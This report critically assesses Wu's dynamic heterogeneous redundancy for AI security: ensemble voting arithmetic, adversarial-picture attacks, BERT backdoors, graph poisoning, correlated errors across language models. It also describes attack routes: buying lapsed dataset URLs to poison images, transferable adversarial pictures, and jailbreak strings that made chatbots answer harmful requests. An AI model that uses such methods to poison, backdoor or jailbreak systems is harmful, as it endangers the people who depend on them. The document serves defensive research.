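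It is harder to ensure that a dataset hasn't changed, because many datasets are only lists of web addresses. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues noticed that some of these addresses had lapsed and were for sale. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of the pictures in either of two large datasets, and anyone who downloaded that dataset afterwards would have received the attacker's pictures. A publisher can attach a checksum, a short code computed from each picture, so that downloaders can discard any picture that has changed. But this check also rejects pictures that a website has only resized, and it doesn't catch a bad picture that was already there when the publisher made the list.

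Some AI systems are exposed by insecure settings rather than hidden flaws. OECD's *Risks of Unprotected AI Large Models* (2025) summarises press reports that nearly 90% of servers running privately deployed large models lacked proper safeguards. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine, requires no password by default. Trend Micro warns that owners often leave it open to the internet, which could give an intruder access to the whole computer, not just the model. An owner can check these settings in minutes, so such cases are weak evidence for the claim that nobody can remove all the flaws.

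For most of the stack, though, the buyer has to rely on what others say. In *网络安全战略与方法发展现状、趋势及展望* (2025), a review of cybersecurity strategies, Wu and colleagues recommended moving responsibility for security from users to manufacturers. 马 reports that in January 2026 Wu proposed copying the car industry, with testing standards that companies can follow, governments can enforce and users can trust.

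### Wu's October 2026 speech

On 21 October 2026 Wu spoke in Beijing at a conference held by the security company NSFOCUS. The most detailed account, 看点时报's *驭智·HARNESS 以智慧安全重构攻防新秩序* (2026), reads like the host's press release and mostly paraphrases him. In the title of his talk, Wu called for a move from the "art of confrontation" to the "science of construction". He said that AI-driven attacks were outgrowing human experts, that AI was transforming both the search for vulnerabilities and the planning of attacks, and that traditional passive defence could not keep up. He argued that engineers should therefore build security into digital systems throughout design and manufacture, and make it the default.

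According to the heading above this account, endogenous structures make security "inevitable" (必然), a stronger claim than Wu makes in his papers. He also has products to promote. He gave a talk on the same theme in Nanjing in December, and Xinhua reported that he and an executive of the carmaker SAIC unveiled a production car with an endogenous security system at the same event.

The speech was about AI as a threat to digital systems in general. According to 马, Wu had said in January that most current problems with AI arise without any attacker, so exercises that pit attackers against defenders can't find them. The two positions are compatible, because a model can fail by itself while other AI systems make the common problems underneath it easier to exploit.

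There is good evidence that AI has become a capable attacker. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and planted no vulnerabilities in it, so the result also supports Wu's view that careful engineering still leaves flaws. But the models ran with their safeguards off, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network, so the test doesn't show whether defenders can keep up.

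### Does AI help defenders as much?

The main reply to Wu is that defenders can use the same models. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model with unusual hacking ability, so they could secure their software first. Tencent's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026) relays Anthropic's announcement that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws across all major operating systems and browsers. Many had gone unnoticed for ten or even twenty years, according to 环球时报 (Global Times). Cisco's Eric Wenger says in Mayer Brown's *Eight Years to Eight Weeks* (2026) that such models let Cisco check 1.8 billion lines of code in eight weeks instead of an expected eight years, with about 3% false alarms. However, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real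 jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

Figures like Cisco's don't include the flaws that the search missed. A contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, which ended in August 2025, gives some idea of how many a search can miss, because the organisers had planted 70 flaws in widely used software. According to IPA's *AIセキュリティ短信 2025年 9月号* (2026), a bulletin from a Japanese government agency, the finalists' AI systems missed 16 of the planted flaws and repaired only 43; they also found 18 real flaws that were previously unknown, and took 45 minutes on average to produce and apply a patch.

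Better tools for finding flaws don't help attackers and defenders equally. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the defender searches first and repairs everything found, and each side has the same independent chance p of finding any given flaw. The attacker would then find, on average, 100 × p × (1 − p) unrepaired flaws, which is 9 when p is 10%, 25 when p is 50%, and 9 again when p is 90%. As the tools improve, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later. These numbers are invented. If both sides use similar models, they will also tend to find the same flaws, which favours whoever searches first. But even when p is 99%, the attacker has about a 63% chance of finding at least one unrepaired flaw, and one may be enough.

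The calculation assumes that defenders go first and that their repairs reach every machine, but the defenders' head start may be short. Tencent reported in April that experts expected models with freely downloadable weights to catch up with Mythos within about six months. In August the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards because it judged the model very good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A group of leading AI scientists had warned in London in April that attackers with limited skills might acquire some state-level methods within a year, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

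Many people outside Wu's group agree that security should be built in at the design stage, but they don't necessarily want his design. Cable (2026), in *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?*, points out that AI is speeding up the writing of new software as well as the discovery of flaws. One of his remedies is memory safety, which some languages provide by stopping a program from writing past the end of its memory. Google adopted such languages for much of Android's new code, and memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. This approach prevents one kind of flaw, whereas Wu would accept that the components are flawed and compare their outputs.

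## Can several different models together be safer than any one of them?

Even if nobody can make a single model trustworthy, an engineer can run several and compare their answers. Wu's approach, dynamic heterogeneous redundancy (DHR), does this. He designed it for computer and network equipment in general, and the 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues applies it to deep learning. Wu is a co-author of that paper, credited in its contribution statement with theoretical guidance and help with the writing, so he shares responsibility for its claims about AI.

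A DHR system that reads road signs would work in four steps.

1. A distributor sends each picture to three models that do the same job but differ in structure, training data or training method.
2. Each model classifies the picture without seeing the others' answers.
3. An arbiter compares the answers and passes one on, for example the majority's.
4. If a model disagrees with the rest, a scheduler takes it out of service and brings in a different one from a reserve pool.

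The models have to differ because identical copies share their flaws. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996 after its guidance computer failed. The backup ran the same software and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. Wu took the idea of dissimilar components from flight controllers of the 1970s. He added the fourth step because an attacker can study a fixed set of components by trial and error and reuse whatever works.

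The design rests on what Wu calls the "relatively correct axiom": everyone has shortcomings, but people who do the same task independently rarely make the same mistake. Researchers at a Chengdu university and an institute of the state electronics group CETC call this independence DHR's "core assumption" in their survey *Theoretical Foundations and Architectural Evolution of Cyberspace Endogenous Security* (2026).

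In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption on ordinary software. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often as would be expected if the failures were independent.

### What shared errors do to a vote

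Suppose three models each choose between two answers, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7% of cases and all three in 0.1%, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Now suppose half of each model's errors are ones that all three make. The models then fail together on 5% of inputs, and on the rest each fails independently about 5.3% of the time.

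| Relation between the models' errors | Majority wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Half shared by all three | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| All shared | 10% | 10% |

The last column matters more for security because the arbiter can't detect a common-mode failure, in which all three models give the same wrong answer. When one model disagrees, which Wu calls a differential-mode failure, the arbiter can at least detect that something is wrong. Sharing half the errors only doubles the majority's error rate, but it makes undetected failures fifty times as common.

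Voting also helps only if the models are right most of the time. If an attack fools each of three models 60% of the time, independently, it fools the majority 65% of the time.

When there are more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. Zhang and colleagues accept that one altered picture can fool several models, but argue that the models will usually give different wrong answers, so an attacker can hardly make them all give the same one. But in 2017 Yanpei Liu and colleagues had already altered pictures to make several models give the same chosen wrong answer, and many of these pictures then got that answer from a model they had not used to make the pictures.

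The 2024 paper also has a mathematical condition for when an ensemble (a group of models that answer jointly) withstands an attack. A model's "safety space" for a given picture is the set of alterations that leave its answer correct. The ensemble averages its members' probabilities. With three members, an alteration is inside the ensemble's safety space if

P₁(right) + P₂(right) + P₃(right) > P₁(wrong) + P₂(wrong) + P₃(wrong)

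where "wrong" is the incorrect answer with the highest total. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the ensemble is unlikely to err unless an attack leads most of its members to the same wrong answer. That does not follow. Say two models give "stop" 55% and "speed limit" 45%, while a third, under attack, gives "stop" 1% and "speed limit" 99%. The totals are 1.11 for "stop" and 1.89 for "speed limit", so the ensemble misreads the sign although two of its three members read it correctly. This is a realistic worry, because attacks often make a model very confident in its mistake.

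Counting each model's vote once would avoid the problem, but in a choice between two answers, a majority vote withstands only the alterations that at least two of the three models withstand. If no two models withstood the same alteration, the vote would withstand none. Differences between models therefore help only when each model is already fairly robust, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that a system can stay robust "even when individual models lack robustness".

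### Attacks on one member

Most of the group's experiments attack one model and check whether the others survive. In one, Zhang and colleagues took about 10,000 pictures in five categories and processed them in eleven ways, for example by keeping only the outlines. They trained a copy of ResNet-18, a small standard image classifier, on each version. They then altered pictures to fool one model and gave them to the rest. The attacked model's accuracy fell from about 95% or more to between 3% and 21%, while the best of the other models always stayed above 92%. (The text mentions a fall to below 1%, but the lowest figure in the table is 2.6%.)

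However, a user can't know beforehand which model will be best. In two of the eleven attacks, only four models kept at least 80% accuracy, which is too few for a reliable majority. The table gives no accuracy for a vote among all eleven models.

A test on ImageNet100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, measured the combined answer. The group trained three ResNet-18 models with a method that makes their weights more different from one another, then attacked one of them with PGD, which alters a picture in small steps that each raise the model's loss. Without an attack, accuracy was about 84%. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.003, a single model scored 8.5% and the three together scored 64.2%. At 0.005, they scored 11.2% and 56.4% respectively.

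That is a large gain, but against very small changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.005 is slightly more than one of the 255 increments between black and white, and the usual ImageNet benchmark allows four. The single model also did better under the larger attack, which is odd because an attacker with more freedom should do at least as well. The ten-step attack may not have found the worst alterations.

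Evidence from outside Wu's group also suggests that combining models makes them safer, at least against attacks on one member. *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception* (2020) describes an ImageNet ensemble that combined the target model with four others and gave the best defence against eight of nine attacks. The defence depended on how much the models' predictions differed, and adding more models made little difference.

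It is not obvious how to train models to differ in the right way. Zhang and colleagues train them to have different weights, which takes less computation than training directly for gradient diversity, meaning that the models respond differently to small changes in the input. But reordering the units inside a network rearranges its weights without changing its answer to any input, so models with different weights can still respond identically. *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2025, adds that, to a first approximation, an ensemble's loss under attack depends not only on gradient diversity but also on how vulnerable the individual members are, how much their predictions differ, and how these differences interact with the gradients.

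### Attacks on the whole ensemble

An attacker who knows all the models can search for one alteration that raises their combined loss. Zhang and colleagues also ran this harder test on ImageNet100, using five attack methods. Their ensemble lost accuracy but resisted step-by-step attacks better than two earlier ensemble methods, ADP and PDD, with a performance loss of about 4% in one setting.

These are weak defences to compare against. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, including ADP, by designing an attack for each. Awad, Akrm and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, call adversarial training the leading defence. It trains a model on attacked pictures with their correct labels. The joint-attack test did not include a single model hardened this way, so it can't support the 2024 paper's claim that DHR beats existing defences.

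Combining DHR with adversarial training is an obvious next step, but it may also help attackers. Awad and colleagues found that attacks made on adversarially trained models carry over to other models more easily. An attacker who gets hold of one such model in a DHR system could use it to make better attacks on the rest.

The group also tried a printed patch meant to hide the person carrying it from a camera. They designed the patch against one object detector and tested it on two others. The targeted detector and one of the others missed the person, while the third found them. A majority vote would therefore have missed the person, although Zhang and colleagues present the result as a success for the ensemble. The system could instead raise an alarm whenever any one detector detects a person. That would have worked here, but it would also let through every detector's false alarms.

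The group tested its ensemble of object detectors in a real-world trial at the sixth "QiangWang" Mimic Defense International Elite Challenge, a hacking contest, and reports that the ensemble resisted the contestants' attacks. But the group also organised the contest and showed the contestants only one of the ensemble's models, so the result is more evidence about attacks on a single member. It would carry over to a deployed system if the owner can keep the other models secret, which is harder if they are built from models that anyone can download.

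### Backdoors and poisoned data

In the backdoor experiments, the protection often comes from something other than comparing answers. In one, Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors in BERT, a language model they used to classify short texts. They made three partly cleaned copies, each with a different repair method, and trained a "student" model to imitate all three. On film reviews, one standard attack worked every time before the repair and 6.5% of the time after it. Across all the attacks and tasks in the paper's table, the success rate after repair averages about 15%, although its text gives 24%.

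Much of what remains may be ordinary error, since a model that is often wrong will sometimes output the attacker's label by chance. The repair reduced accuracy on clean film reviews from 91.6% to 80.2%, and by similar amounts on the other tasks, though the group writes that performance was "not significantly affected". The finished product is a single model with no arbiter or reserve pool, so the result provides little evidence about DHR.

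Another method plants extra backdoors in an image model and then trains the model to ignore them. This tends to disable the attacker's backdoor as well. The group reports that attacks on the treated models almost never worked.

To test a defence against poisoning, the group used two networks of scientific papers linked by citations, in which a model has to work out each paper's subject. An attacker adds or removes links before training. One part of the defence cleans up the links, another uses the papers' contents, and a final part combines the results. The defence lost less accuracy than four other methods, over ten runs each. This is good evidence for using two sources of information when an attacker has tampered with one of them. An attacker who could also change the papers' contents would be a harder test.

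### Do different language models make different mistakes?

The 2024 paper leaves chatbots for future work. The independence assumption looks doubtful for chatbots, because companies train their models on much of the same internet text, with similar methods, and sometimes on each other's output.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, choosing randomly among the wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that models' mistakes become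 more alike as the models improve. This is a problem for DHR, since an engineer would want to build an ensemble from the best models available.

These studies measured ordinary mistakes. An attacker looks for inputs on which models fail together, so the rate of shared errors on ordinary questions probably understates the danger. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used freely available models to find strings of odd-looking text that make a chatbot answer harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-3.5 for more than 80% of requests, but on Claude 2 for only about 2%. One of the free models was trained on ChatGPT conversations, which may explain part of the gap. So some pairs of models fail differently, but an engineer would have to test which ones, and repeat the tests whenever a company updates its model.

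### Wu's reply

Wu anticipated the objection about shared failures, and expects such common-mode failures to be extremely unlikely under DHR, though not impossible. He writes that an attacker would need "precise and coordinated attacks" that hit different components in the same way at the same moment, while the system keeps changing, and that a successful attack may work only once.

This reply is reasonable for servers. Breaking into two different operating systems usually takes two different exploits, and the attacker has to make both systems produce the same false output. With image classifiers, though, the distributor sends the same altered picture to every model, so the attacker doesn't have to coordinate separate attacks.

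Replacement also works less well for models than for servers. An engineer can restore a hacked server to a clean state, but reloading a model brings back the same weights with the same weaknesses. The reserve pool would have to hold models with different weaknesses, and an attacker could still look for alterations that fool most of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only diversity, using simple voting and averaging. They left the dynamic part of DHR for later, so nobody has yet shown that this part helps a deep learning system.

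The arbiter's job is harder with chatbots, because three of them will rarely write the same paragraph, whereas three classifiers can all answer "stop". Deciding whether the chatbots' answers mean the same thing probably requires another language model, with the weaknesses that Wu's group attributes to all of them. Running three large models also costs roughly three times as much as running one.

DHR looks more promising against the common problems, which are flaws in the underlying software and chips. An owner could run the same model under two frameworks on chips from different makers. The outputs should match except for tiny rounding differences, so the arbiter could compare them easily. A malformed file that takes over one image library will often fail against another. If the outputs differed, the owner would need a third version to tell which of the two was at fault. This setup would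 not catch a backdoor in the weights, because every version would contain it.

Most tests of DHR still come from people close to Wu. *Dynamic heterogeneous redundancy-based endogenous security and safety for connected automated vehicles* (2025) presents preliminary test results for cars, from a team that includes his Purple Mountain Laboratories. The survey from Chengdu, *Theoretical Foundations and Architectural Evolution of Cyberspace Endogenous Security*, cites a pilot in a working 5G network, where a related security system used less than 3% of processor and memory capacity and the core service was available 99.999% of the time. Those figures measure resource use and uptime. Testing the axiom would require someone outside the group to attack all the components together and count how often they fail in the same way.
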